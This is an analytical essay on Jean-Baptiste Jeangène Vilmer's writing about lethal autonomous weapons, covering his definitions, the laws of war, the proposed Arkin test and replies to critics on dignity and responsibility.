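# Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer on autonomous weapons, just war and the laws of war

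## Who Vilmer is, which weapons he means and which rules apply

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer is a French philosopher, jurist and political scientist who has written since 2012 about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that choose and attack their targets without a human. He argues that states should regulate these weapons rather than ban them in advance. He proposes that a machine should not have to respect the laws of war perfectly, but at least as well as a human soldier would in similar circumstances.

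*Short CV* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2024) lists doctorates in philosophy and political science, a master's degree in international law, and a research post at McGill University from 2011 to 2013, where he worked on armed drones, targeted killings and the robotization of armies. While there he wrote *Robots létaux autonomes* (2012), which opens by noting that the French army hoped to use autonomous robots by 2035. In 2013 he joined the policy planning staff of the French foreign ministry, where his work covered autonomous weapons. He was part of the French delegation in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016, when states held their first meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons.

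According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019), he moved to the defence ministry in June 2016 to direct its research institute, IRSEM. He stayed until 2022. From 2020 to 2023 he also belonged to the Defence Ethics Committee, which reports to the defence minister and gave an opinion on autonomous weapons in 2021. He has since returned to diplomacy, and Said (2026), in *France pledges to bolster ties with Tanzania in promoting tourism*, names him as France's ambassador to Tanzania.

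Vilmer writes in his own name, and his articles carry a disclaimer saying so, but France, the state he served, had a stake in the question. It started the multilateral debate in 2013 and chaired the first Geneva meeting. At the 2016 meeting it wanted the final text to avoid any mention of a preventive ban, as Vilmer reported in *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016). His official and scholarly work also overlapped. In that article he recommended a non-binding text on LAWS modelled on an existing document about private military companies, a parallel he had first drawn in a ministry note of July 2014. The author's note to the French original of his main article, *Terminator Ethics* (2014), mentions his teaching at Sciences Po in Paris but not his ministry post. The English version, *Terminator Ethics* (2015), carries a disclaimer that names the ministry. These ties don't count against his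 arguments, but they are a reason for some care where he describes what states want or recommends a definition for the debate, because there his preferences and France's tend to coincide.

### Automated weapons, autonomous weapons and the loop

Many weapons already fire without a human pulling the trigger, but Vilmer does not count most of them as autonomous. An automated system performs a task its makers fixed in advance, in surroundings they could foresee, and always responds to the same signal in the same way. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a gun system the US Navy has used since 1980 to defend its ships. In 2014 he compared it to a vending machine because both perform a set action after a set signal, though the Phalanx is more refined. An autonomous system, by contrast, decides whether and when to act in a changing environment, so its behaviour is harder to predict.

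Jeangène Vilmer (2021) classed mines as automated weapons in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. A mine explodes when its sensor detects an object. It does not learn or adapt, and he held that it has no need to, because its environment does not change. That is much truer of a Phalanx on the open sea than of a mine, because civilians walk into minefields, sometimes years after the soldiers have left. A mine can work entirely predictably and still be indiscriminate, because it reacts to a child as it does to an infantryman. Vilmer had made this point himself in 2014, when he wrote that antipersonnel mines violate the rule of distinction between civilians and combatants.

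His 2021 wording also made the definition of autonomy stricter by requiring a weapon to learn as well as adapt. Suppose a weapon's makers train its software beforehand and then freeze it. In the field, the weapon adapts to what its sensors pick up but learns nothing new. It is therefore autonomous under the 2014 definition but arguably not under the 2021 one.

The usual way of sorting weapons by human involvement speaks of a "loop" of decision. Vilmer set it out in 2014 roughly like this:

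| Category | Human role | Examples | Accepted use in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A human decides each shot | Homing missiles, armed drones, intercontinental ballistic missiles | Lethal, in attack and defence |
| On the loop | The weapon picks and engages targets; a human supervises and can stop it | Antimissile defences | Lethal, but only in defence and against objects, not directly against people |
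| Out of the loop | The weapon picks and engages targets; nobody supervises | Electronic jamming | Non-lethal, against objects |

LAWS raise the question whether the autonomy in the bottom row may be lethal, and whether it may be so against people.

Vilmer found this scheme useful but too tidy. Autonomy, he wrote in the French original, is not a staircase with three steps but a continuum of many degrees. A single machine can change category during a mission, from remote control to supervision to no supervision at all, and only in that last mode is it a LAWS. The Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas, has a reputation as an autonomous weapon although autonomy is just one of its settings. Functions can differ within one weapon as well: it may move autonomously and fire automatically. (Only targeting and firing matter for the debate, in his view. Navigation does not.)

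Weapons also evolve, sometimes without any visible change. In 2016 Vilmer observed that a piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous one would differ in their software, not their airframe. On his account, anyone drafting a ban has no natural place to draw the line, and an inspector would have little to look at afterwards. By 2022 he was calling the three loop categories unconvincing.

### The 2014 definition and the "false problem" of full autonomy

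Some supporters of LAWS preferred to leave the term undefined, hoping to avoid the debate. Vilmer thought this was a miscalculation. He wanted a restrictive definition so that opponents could not lump LAWS together with armed drones, missiles and missile defences. He defined a LAWS as a weapon system that, once activated, can acquire and engage targets without human intervention or supervision, while adapting to a changing environment.

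Each part of Vilmer's definition excludes some weapons. "Without intervention" leaves out armed drones, whose operators decide when to fire. "Without supervision" leaves out missile defences with an operator at the screen. "Adapting" leaves out mines, and also a Phalanx, even if nobody is watching it. At the time, the US government, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions and the campaign group Human Rights Watch used a definition covering weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Vilmer treated this as a shorter version of his own, but it is much wider. It contains no condition about supervision or adaptation, and read literally it covers a Phalanx on its automatic setting.

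In 2014 Vilmer took the absence of "supervision" to mean that nobody is watching the weapon, so a weapon with a remote off switch could still count as a LAWS. Two years later he conceded that a weapon with a permanent link to a human would not really be autonomous.

Vilmer objected to the term "fully autonomous" because a weapon acts on its own only "once activated", after humans have designed it, programmed it and decided where to deploy it. A weapon would be fully autonomous only if other machines had designed and programmed it, which he regarded as science fiction. He accused all sides of exploiting the phrase. Manufacturers and ministries used it to advertise. The British defence ministry, for example, presented its Taranis drone prototype as fully autonomous without having shown that it could choose and strike targets unaided. The Dutch campaign group PAX cited a poll in which most American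 respondents opposed totally autonomous lethal robots, but dropped the word "totally". Some states defined LAWS as fully autonomous so that they could dismiss the subject by declaring that such uncontrollable weapons were of little military interest and that nobody would build them. Vilmer concluded that the real dispute concerns partly autonomous weapons and how much human control they need.

The criticism of states is striking because France itself went on to define LAWS narrowly. By Jeangène Vilmer's account, the French delegation at the 2016 meeting defined them as fully autonomous weapons that have no communication or control link to the chain of command and can teach themselves. In 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, and put everything more realistic into a separate category of partially autonomous weapons. Jeangène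 Vilmer himself raised the objection that France was renouncing something nobody had ever wanted while legitimizing the rest. He called it "a legitimate concern" and replied that the committee had meant to add rigour, not to approve any category of weapon.

Vilmer therefore uses "fully autonomous" in at least three senses: a weapon with no human involved at any stage, one with no link to command after launch, and one that can rewrite its own rules. His claim that nobody will build such weapons is safe for the first sense, but much weaker for a weapon that loses its link after launch or operates without one. Vilmer himself counted independence from communications among the advantages of LAWS, because an enemy can jam a link.

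He also assumed throughout 2014 and 2016 that LAWS did not yet exist. Most delegations in Geneva agreed, though Pakistan disputed it, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of critics, said that several states were developing them. By 2021 he was listing existing weapons as partially autonomous, among them the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* now describes autonomous and AI-enabled systems as commonly used in armed conflict. That phrase covers far more than Vilmer's definition, so it does not show that LAWS in his sense exist, but arguments about partly autonomous weapons now concern weapons in use.

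### The choice of weapon in just-war theory

Just-war theory, the ethics of war, has two main parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns when a state may go to war, and its tests include a just cause, legitimate authority and last resort. *Jus in bello* concerns how the parties may fight, regardless of who was right to go to war.

In 2022 Vilmer placed the ethics of weapons within both *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello*. The choice of weapon enters *jus ad bellum* through proportionality, because a state under attack may defend itself, but not by any means it likes. An army that answered a border skirmish with a nuclear strike would fail this test even if its cause were just. Mostly, though, the choice of weapon belongs to *jus in bello*, which governs what the parties may use once the fighting has started. This account omits another way that weapons can bear on *jus ad bellum*. If machines spare a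 government the loss of its own soldiers, it may stop treating war as a last resort. Vilmer discussed that worry but classed it as a security risk.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, turns *jus in bello* into legal rules. It prohibits some weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, and limits the use of others. Vilmer took this as evidence that weapons are not all morally equal, against those who find the idea of an ethical weapon absurd. But he thought the way a weapon is used matters more than the weapon itself. Most war crimes, he argued, come from the misuse of lawful weapons, and rifles, grenades and machetes do more damage than the exotic arms that ethicists prefer to discuss. Autonomous weapons posed a different problem, because they take over part of that use from people. This puts some strain on his principle, since if a weapon's legitimacy depends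 mainly on how people use it, somebody also has to judge the part the machine performs.

### The rules of IHL

The rules that matter most for LAWS come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and several of them depend on the definition of a *military objective*. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Some objects, such as tanks, are military by nature. Others become objectives through their location, purpose or use, as a farmhouse does when snipers fire from it. Lawyers disagree about borderline cases, with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reading the two conditions strictly and the United States reading them loosely.

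*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, combatants and civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. They may target a civilian who is firing a mortar, but not a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight.

*Proportionality* in this legal sense applies to each attack rather than to the war as a whole. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. For example, even if a parked truck is a lawful target, destroying it would not justify bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it. The law has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so the commander has to judge each case.

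The duty to take *precautions in attack* requires the attacker to do everything feasible to avoid such harm, even after the order to fire. A pilot who sees a school bus drive onto the target bridge must call off the strike if that is still possible.

*Article 36* of the Protocol requires a state to check, before a new weapon enters service, whether it would be lawful. A navy that buys a self-targeting torpedo, for example, has to ask whether it can direct the torpedo only at warships. At the 2016 meeting, every state except China and India accepted that such reviews are both required and useful, and eleven described their procedures publicly for the first time. A review covers the normal use that the state expects at the time, not every possible abuse, and the ICRC's Gilles Giacca warned the meeting that much depends on when and where a force deploys the weapon.

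Under the *Martens clause*, from the preamble to a Hague convention of 1899, people remain protected by "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. An army that invented a weapon no treaty mentions could not argue that it was therefore free to use the weapon as it liked. Many opponents of LAWS see the clause as a ground for prohibiting them. Vilmer reads it as a reminder that other law still applies, and thinks it cannot outlaw a weapon by itself.

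## From doubting that machines can obey the laws of war to testing them, 2012 to 2015

Most of these rules require judgement, and in December 2012 Vilmer thought no machine would ever be capable of it. Two years later he described a test that a machine could pass to qualify for use on the battlefield.

### The 2012 case against "ethical" robots

In his 2012 paper, Jeangène Vilmer criticised a group of researchers around Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist. In 2006 Arkin won three years of US Army funding to develop an artificial conscience for lethal robots. When the funding ended, he said that with enough money he could build "ethical" ones within ten or twenty years. Opponents such as Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield doubted that anyone could do it even in the medium term. Jeangène Vilmer went further and wrote that nobody could ever turn moral judgement or common sense into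 an algorithm. He called the belief in ethical robots naive positivism. Those who held it were roboticists, not lawyers, and they imagined the law of war as a list of unambiguous rules that a programmer could write in binary code.

The rule of distinction is harder to program than "fire on combatants, spare civilians" suggests. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's guide to what that means is about a hundred pages long. A soldier may also have tactical reasons to leave a combatant alone. Proportionality is even harder to program. Suppose a robot's sensors show civilians in the building it has orders to attack. Arkin thought a robot that knew more than its commander might behave more ethically by refusing. Vilmer pointed out that the attack could still be lawful, depending on the military value of the target. People argue endlessly about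 such cases, and he held that machines could not make the assessment at all.

He also argued that moral judgement needs emotion. Drawing on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error*, he wrote that people who cannot feel emotions because of brain damage become "excessively utilitarian" and judge ethical questions badly. On this account, emotion produces a judgement and reason then checks it. Crimes happen when the check fails, but a judgement made without emotion is incomplete. He concluded that the law of war makes sense only within moral particularism, the view that people judge each case on its own and do not simply apply rules. He thought robots could not judge cases this way.

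The emotion argument is the weaker of the two. Damasio's patients had lost emotional responses that their decision-making relied on, but that does not mean a system built without emotions must fail in the same way.

The argument about programming has also lost some force, because it depended on the assumption that somebody would have to write out the rules. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues explain in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that modern image recognition learns from examples instead. Developers show a neural network many labelled pictures of people with and without weapons, and training adjusts the network's internal weights to make its answers more accurate, so nobody has to define a rifle. This helps with identifying what someone is holding, but much less with judging whether an attack is proportionate, because people would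 first have to agree on the labels.

Language models now make a fair attempt even at that. *WARBENCH* (2026) put a range of them through 136 military scenarios, and the best complied with the law 92% of the time, the small Llama-3.2-3B only 31%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, more than any other kind. So "incapable" is too strong a word for the machines of 2026, but Vilmer seems to have been right about which rule is hardest. (The benchmark tests decisions, not whether a sensor has picked out the right facts to decide on.)

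### What the 2014 article kept and what it changed

The French *Terminator Ethics* repeats much of the 2012 case, including the claim that roboticists exaggerate their ability to program the law. Vilmer adds that a soldier who is *hors de combat*, out of the fight, is not always easy to recognise. He still considers proportionality harder than distinction because it depends on a strategic and political context about which the machine has no information.

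The standard is new, though. Vilmer argues that opponents should demand only that machines be no more fallible than people. Those who say that machines can never comply with the laws of war are demanding infallibility, he says, even though people often break those laws too.

That is a fair answer to anyone who wants perfection, but it does not address Vilmer's own argument of 2012 that machines cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage at all. A machine that cannot do this falls short of even a mediocre officer. The human standard therefore helps mainly with distinction. For the rest, Vilmer relied on limiting the targets and the places of use.

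Two claims in the French text are in tension. Respect for IHL, he writes, depends on context and deliberation, for which humans are better equipped than computers, and he finds it hard to imagine these weapons ever managing it unless a human in constant contact supplies what they lack. Yet on the next page he says there are no grounds for ruling out that LAWS will one day recognise the wounded as a human would. The English *Terminator Ethics* of March 2015 keeps the second claim and omits the first. The omission may reflect editing rather than a change of mind, since a closing note mentions slight alterations for length and house style. Elsewhere the English version is more pessimistic. It says the machine "simply could not comprehend" the assessment, whereas in the French the machine only lacks knowledge of the context, which somebody could in principle provide.

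### The Arkin test and the duty to deploy

Vilmer took his new standard from the American philosopher George Lucas, who named it after Arkin. Under this standard, a robot meets the legal and moral requirements, and an army may deploy it, once someone has demonstrated that it can respect the laws of war at least as well as a human in similar circumstances. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use the weapon. In practice, testers would have to choose a task and a setting, measure how well soldiers perform, give the machine the same test and compare the results.

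Vilmer describes the Arkin test as an adaptation of the Turing test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a human's. The analogy is loose, because a machine that made far fewer mistakes than any soldier would pass the Arkin test even though it would be easy to tell from a human.

His example comes from Marco Sassòli, a Swiss professor of international law, who told the 2014 Geneva meeting that a system should recognise the wounded "not like God would do, but like a human being would". Vilmer thought testers could begin at once by showing a system a video, having it identify and characterise what the people in it were doing, and comparing its answers with humans'.

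Such a test requires people to label each clip with the correct answer. That is easy when a clip shows a man with his hands up. But if it shows a man on a rooftop with a phone, who may be a lookout, the answer depends on what counts as direct participation in hostilities, so the people labeling it would face the disagreements Vilmer stressed in 2012. Videos also test only recognition, not whether a machine would properly weigh the harm of an attack.

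According to the French text, we are morally obliged, not just permitted, to deploy a system that passes the test. This obligation rests on what Lucas, following the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser, calls the principle of unnecessary risk. In a war that is otherwise legally and morally justified, we ought to minimise the risks to combatants, and so to replace or assist them with machines that pass. The duty is thus owed to one's own soldiers. Only the test protects civilians and the wounded, by guaranteeing that they fare no worse, so a machine exactly as careless as the soldiers it replaced would satisfy both the test and the duty.

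The English version of the sentence opens with "Potentially" and puts the obligation in the conditional. This is more likely due to the translation than to Vilmer softening his position. "Potentially" translates the French *le cas échéant*, roughly "if the case arises", and the translation renders the phrase the same way later, where Vilmer says that it could be immoral not to use such weapons.

### Has anyone run the test?

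No public test appears to meet Vilmer's standard. The closest are two experiments that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away and watched twelve clips in which a stranger appeared and produced a rifle, a camera, a gun or a phone. The right decision was to shoot if the stranger had a weapon and otherwise to hold fire. The trainees chose correctly in 77.6% of cases when the picture was clear and in 69.4% when the researchers had darkened and blurred it. They were confident in both their right and wrong decisions.

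The study tested no machines. Some clips carried labels imitating those of a recognition system, some of them deliberately false, but the labels made no significant difference to the results. The study therefore supplies only the human score for an Arkin test, and that score is not very high, even though participants watched in a calm room and some found the clips too slow.

The other half is disputed. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that image-recognition models often beat people at specific tasks when the test images closely resemble the training images, but that performance can drop quickly when they don't. An enemy has good reason to make what the machine sees differ from its training images. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, expects that combat with machines will eventually be more ethical and humane than combat with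 soldiers. Marta Bo, a critic he quotes, calls the machines' supposedly superior accuracy dubious in light of current conflicts.

Combat has not settled the question either. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, in what was reportedly a Ukrainian test. It remains unclear how well the drones selected targets compared with human pilots, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

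Armies do compare people with machines at other tasks. In a US Air Force experiment that Indian Defense News described in *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026), 97% of the best AI's battle plans were viable, against 48% of the humans'. This is the right kind of comparison, but it tests planning rather than target recognition. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that much about military systems is classified or only partly public. Armies may therefore hold similar results for target recognition, but secret results can't reassure anyone outside the ministry that holds them.

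### Emotions cut both ways

A test of recognition would miss the crimes that soldiers commit knowingly. In 2011 Alexander Blackman, a sergeant in the Royal Marines, shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner and told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention, so he had recognised the man's status. In 2012 Vilmer gave the example of Haditha, where US Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians in November 2005 in revenge for an attack on a convoy.

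The argument for machines rests mainly on cases like these. A machine feels no fear, hatred or desire for revenge, and has no instinct for self-preservation that could lead it to use excessive force. It has no reason to hide evidence, because it does not fear prosecution. Its sensors could also record what the soldiers around it do, which might make them behave better.

Vilmer called this argument double-edged, because LAWS lack the emotions that prevent crimes as well as those that cause them. Somebody might program a machine to commit war crimes, and it would carry them out without question, whereas a soldier might refuse out of compassion, conscience or, if the American officer Dave Grossman is right, a natural inhibition against killing. The commander who sends the machine also still has emotions, and may send it out of revenge.

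He had used the same word in 2012, but that time he concluded against the machines because he thought judgement itself was incomplete without emotion. The 2014 article doesn't mention Damasio, and in it emotion matters through its effects on conduct, which one can in principle count. Vilmer doesn't argue for this change, which is probably the deepest between the two papers, since on the earlier view no score could have shown that a machine judged well.

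Counting would also be lopsided, because an investigation may uncover a massacre, but few people file a report when a soldier decides not to shoot. An Arkin test, which counts violations, would also miss some kinds of restraint. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, stresses that the law permits force against legitimate targets without obliging anyone to use it, and argues that the capacity to go beyond the strict letter of the law is central to the regulation of warfare. A sentry who lets a sleeping enemy conscript live would score no better on such a test than a machine that kills every lawful target in sight.

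### Which errors count?

Even if somebody ran the test properly, it would not be obvious how to interpret the result. In an invented example, soldiers and a machine each encounter 1,000 people whom the law protects, mostly civilians and a few surrendering fighters.

| Protected people | Number | Soldiers wrongly fire on | Machine wrongly fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 980 | 28 (2.9%) | 10 (1.0%) |
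| Surrendering fighters | 20 | 2 (10%) | 10 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 20 (2%) |

The machine does better than the soldiers overall, but a fighter who puts his hands up in front of it has a 50% chance of being shot, five times the risk with the soldiers.

Vilmer's description of machines as no more fallible than humans suggests using the bottom row, on which the machine passes. But his formula includes the words "in similar circumstances", and Sassòli's example concerns the wounded in particular, which suggests that each group needs its own comparison. The second reading seems better, because the duty not to shoot someone who has surrendered is a separate rule, and an army cannot fulfil it by being unusually careful with civilians. The ICRC warns that weapons designed to target people pose unacceptable risks to groups including combatants who are wounded or who surrender.

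The total also depends on how many fighters are surrendering. If 100 of the 1,000 were surrendering and every error rate stayed the same, the soldiers would wrongly fire on about 36 people and the machine on about 59. The two totals are equal when roughly 44 are surrendering. The same machine would therefore pass in one battle and fail in another where more of the enemy were giving up. But judging the results separately would, in the original example, rule out a machine that wrongly fires on ten fewer people than the soldiers do.

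Some scholars doubt that lawyers can learn much from such contests. Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock, whose work the Asser Institute presented in *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), call for scrutiny of the assumptions behind comparing humans with AI and of the comparison's usefulness for the law of targeting.

### Wood: distinction governs attacks, not weapons

Nathan Wood, an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks critics of autonomous weapons have misread the principle of distinction, on which they rely. Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that it binds the people who attack. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a child, yet nobody concludes that all bombs are unlawful. The question is always whether a particular use of a weapon, in a particular place, is indiscriminate.

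He also finds the rule less demanding than critics suppose. The law protects those who clearly express an intention to surrender, so nobody has to guess what an enemy wants. Laying down arms and raising one's hands are patterns that machines can recognise. The duty to spare the wounded depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker, so an infantryman clearing a trench has to notice more than a pilot overhead. This difference matters for the Arkin test, which doesn't specify which human the machine should match. A small drone hovering over a trench may see what the infantryman sees, and it would be odd to hold it to the pilot's lower standard just because it flies.

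Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, and he stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will probably shoot three to five civilians after mistaking a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood holds that using the drone is lawful. Since the law also requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, he thinks choosing the bomb would be illegal.

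The obvious objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and only executes a process, so the attack is the commander's, and the commander has directed it at the command centre. This argument is ingenious but not wholly convincing, because if the building is the target, any person the drone shoots inside it becomes incidental harm, however poor its aim. Under the law, a person also counts as a civilian in case of doubt, a rule Wood himself invokes for wars without uniforms. A drone that fires on people holding mops does not seem to follow this rule.

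If Wood is right, the legal standard is how a machine compares with the other weapons available, not the Arkin test. A machine that did worse than a careful infantryman could still be lawful, even obligatory, if the alternative was a bomb. The duty Wood describes also has a different source from the one in *Terminator Ethics*, since it exists for the sake of civilians.

### Eggert: lawful killing can still be wrong

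Linda Eggert's objection would stand even if a machine never broke the law. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, starts from the fact that IHL gives both sides the same permission to kill. Russian soldiers in Ukraine may lawfully kill Ukrainian soldiers, and civilians too if the deaths are unintended, necessary and proportionate to the military advantage. She says this is morally absurd, because no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal.

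She accepts that there are good reasons for the law to be so permissive. Soldiers often cannot know whether their cause is just. Some fight under duress, others because their government has lied to them, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives. But these are reasons to make allowances for people. A robot is neither innocent nor culpable and does not struggle to do the right thing under fire, so she sees no case for giving it the same permission. She thinks a machine should be judged by whether it can spare those who have a moral right not to be harmed.

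Eggert considers the reply that a robot is only a weapon, and that the people who deploy it may be as mistaken or misled as any soldier. She answers that a justification for letting humans do wrong does not automatically apply to machines. That is true, but the commander may still act in ignorance or under duress. Her point about self-defence is harder to answer. A soldier may shoot to save his own life, but a machine sent in his place has no life to protect.

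The objection counts against Vilmer's claim that a robot which passes the Arkin test meets the moral requirements as well as the legal ones. It counts less against the duty to deploy, which he limits to justified wars. Eggert's own standard would be very hard to apply, since a machine would have to identify who is morally liable to attack, which she concedes is notoriously difficult. One option she offers, until the law can protect individual rights better, is to keep autonomous weapons away from people and use them only against property.

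## His replies on human dignity and responsibility, 2012 to 2022

Other objections besides Eggert's would also remain if the machines improved. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) follows the ICRC in separating objections about the limits of technology, which may lapse as technology improves, from ethical objections that apply whatever a machine can do. The claim that killing by machine violates human dignity is of the second kind. The claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for such a killing fits there less clearly, because if a machine never broke the law, there would be no crimes to answer for. The objection would then stand only if someone must also be responsible for lawful deaths, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks.

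### The dignity objection

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the objection in a 2013 report. He wrote that even if autonomous weapons saved lives on average, one would have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill and when. In a passage that only the French *Terminator Ethics* quotes, he added that if it is wrong, no other argument can justify using them, however competent they are. He meant this to apply to enemy fighters too.

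Peter Asaro, who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sparrow and two others, compared killing with a trial. A defendant has a right to have people consider the case and answer for the verdict, so a program could not give anyone a trial even if its verdicts were always correct. Asaro argued in 2012 that a person must likewise consider the life an attack will take before the attack begins, and that an army cannot hand that duty to an automated process. If a machine tells civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, the army should have it advise a soldier.

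Sparrow published his version in 2016 in an article titled *Robots and Respect*. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply with the same title, summarize it as starting from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre". Nagel held that whatever we do to an enemy intentionally should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier who aims at an enemy can do this. When a LAWS selects the target, Sparrow wrote, in some fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether that person lives. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, gives a shorter version, arguing that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to put "a mere means in a position to decide how to treat persons".

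### What Vilmer answers

Vilmer replied in 2014 that people who call it wrong in principle to let a machine open fire are assuming what they need to prove. He said they do not define dignity or explain how the machine violates it. In *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), the English version of his article on the Geneva debates, he called terms such as dignity "vague and grandiose words", a phrase he borrowed from Raymond Aron, the French theorist of international relations. He also noted that the Geneva meeting's panel on ethics included no philosophers.

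This is probably a fair description of diplomatic speeches, but it is unfair to Asaro, who had published his argument about trials two years before *Terminator Ethics*, and to Sparrow's 2016 article. Vilmer listed Sparrow's article and the replies to it in a footnote to the sentence in which he called the deontological position "a belief without reason", but he did not discuss the article.

Opponents often support the dignity objection with the Martens clause, which Vilmer reads only as a reminder that other law still applies. By 2022 he was adding that the principle had always been contested. He seems right that the clause is not itself a ban. But many campaigners cite it when they ask states for a new treaty, and for that purpose it only has to give states a reason to write one. It is harder for them to establish what the "public conscience" mentioned in the clause requires. Polls are the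 obvious evidence, but Vilmer had found that PAX left out the key word in one.

He also asked whether it matters morally that a machine rather than a human kills a lawful target, and whether the killer is the machine or the person who programmed it. A LAWS has functional autonomy, meaning that it masters the basic processes it needs to reach a goal somebody else has set. It does not have autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to give oneself one's own rules. On this view, humans do the killing, and the LAWS is an unusually complicated tool.

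The ICRC answers that the intent of the person who activates a weapon must be closely linked to the consequences of the specific attack, and that it is not enough for humans to have developed, deployed and activated the weapon. The link is close when an officer releases a torpedo at a warship on the horizon, but very weak when an officer releases a hundred drones over a district for a week to look for gunmen, although humans programmed and launched both weapons. The ICRC is most worried about the loss of agency and dignity when a weapon targets people directly.

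Vilmer's own position also included some grand language of the kind he had objected to in Geneva. The French ethics committee on which he sat rejected fully autonomous weapons partly because they conflicted with French soldiers' commitments to "honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity", though this referred to the dignity of soldiers rather than victims.

### Consequentialism and the lesser evil

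Vilmer's replies rest on an ethical view he calls consequentialist, which judges acts by their results. Deontologists, by contrast, hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, so a strict one will not lie even to prevent harm. In 2022 Vilmer combined his consequentialism with a "realist" ethics of the lesser evil. He took this from Aron, who said that politics is never a struggle between good and evil but one of the preferable against the detestable. On this view, no weapon is good, so the useful question is which available weapon is preferable.

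This fits a little awkwardly with his respect for IHL. The law forbids killing prisoners even when killing them might do some good, and the Arkin test, his standard for machines, measures how well they respect the law, not how many lives they save. He could say that fixed rules produce better results than letting every commander weigh the consequences. But an opponent could then propose another fixed rule, that machines must not choose human targets, and defend it in the same way.

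### Hiroshima, Aleppo and the ship at sea

Vilmer answers the dignity objection mainly by comparing LAWS strikes with bombings by human pilots. On 28 March 2014 he questioned Sparrow at a conference in Toronto. According to Vilmer, Sparrow's approach forced Sparrow to conclude that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Sparrow does not justify, respected their victims' dignity more than any LAWS strike would, simply because the bombers had human pilots. The evidence for this concession is Vilmer's report, which does not quote Sparrow.

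In 2016 Jeangène Vilmer wanted to ask Heyns whether an indiscriminate bombardment by humans is always preferable to a targeted strike by a LAWS, even when the bombardment causes far more collateral damage. In 2022 he compared the bombings of Guernica, Dresden, Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Aleppo with a LAWS strike on an enemy ship in mid-ocean that kills no civilians. He concluded that the carpet-bombing of Aleppo was less dignified than such a strike, because dignity depends more on a bombardment's effects than on the weapon used.

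Vilmer's comparison changes both who chooses the target and how many people die. Nearly everyone will prefer the strike on the ship, but the difference in deaths is enough to explain why. To test the dignity objection, we have to hold the deaths equal. Suppose a pilot could select a ship and sink it with a missile, or a LAWS could find and sink the same ship unaided, and the same forty sailors would drown either way. If nothing else differs, a consequentialist has no reason to prefer either strike. Heyns and Sparrow think the LAWS strike is wrong in a way that the pilot's is not, and the comparison with Aleppo doesn't show whether they are right. Vilmer also counts only civilians, whereas Heyns's objection covers the sailors too.

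My guess would be that most people don't care much who picks out a ship.

 They may care more when a machine picks one conscript out of a crowd.

The comparison also saddles deontologists with more than they need to claim. Vilmer has them saying that death by machine is always *worse* than death at human hands, when they need only say that it is always *wrong*. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong does not have to rank one act of torture above a massacre, and Sparrow can condemn Hiroshima and the LAWS strike alike. (Hiroshima is not an easy example for a consequentialist either, since its defenders have long argued that it saved more lives than it took.)

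The comparison does matter when an army is going to attack a town with either unguided bombs or a LAWS. Heyns's statement that no other argument can justify using the LAWS then implies that the army should use the bombs, which is a very uncomfortable conclusion. Asaro's alternative is to let the machine find the target and have a human decide whether to attack, but this fails when the enemy jams the link or there is no time.

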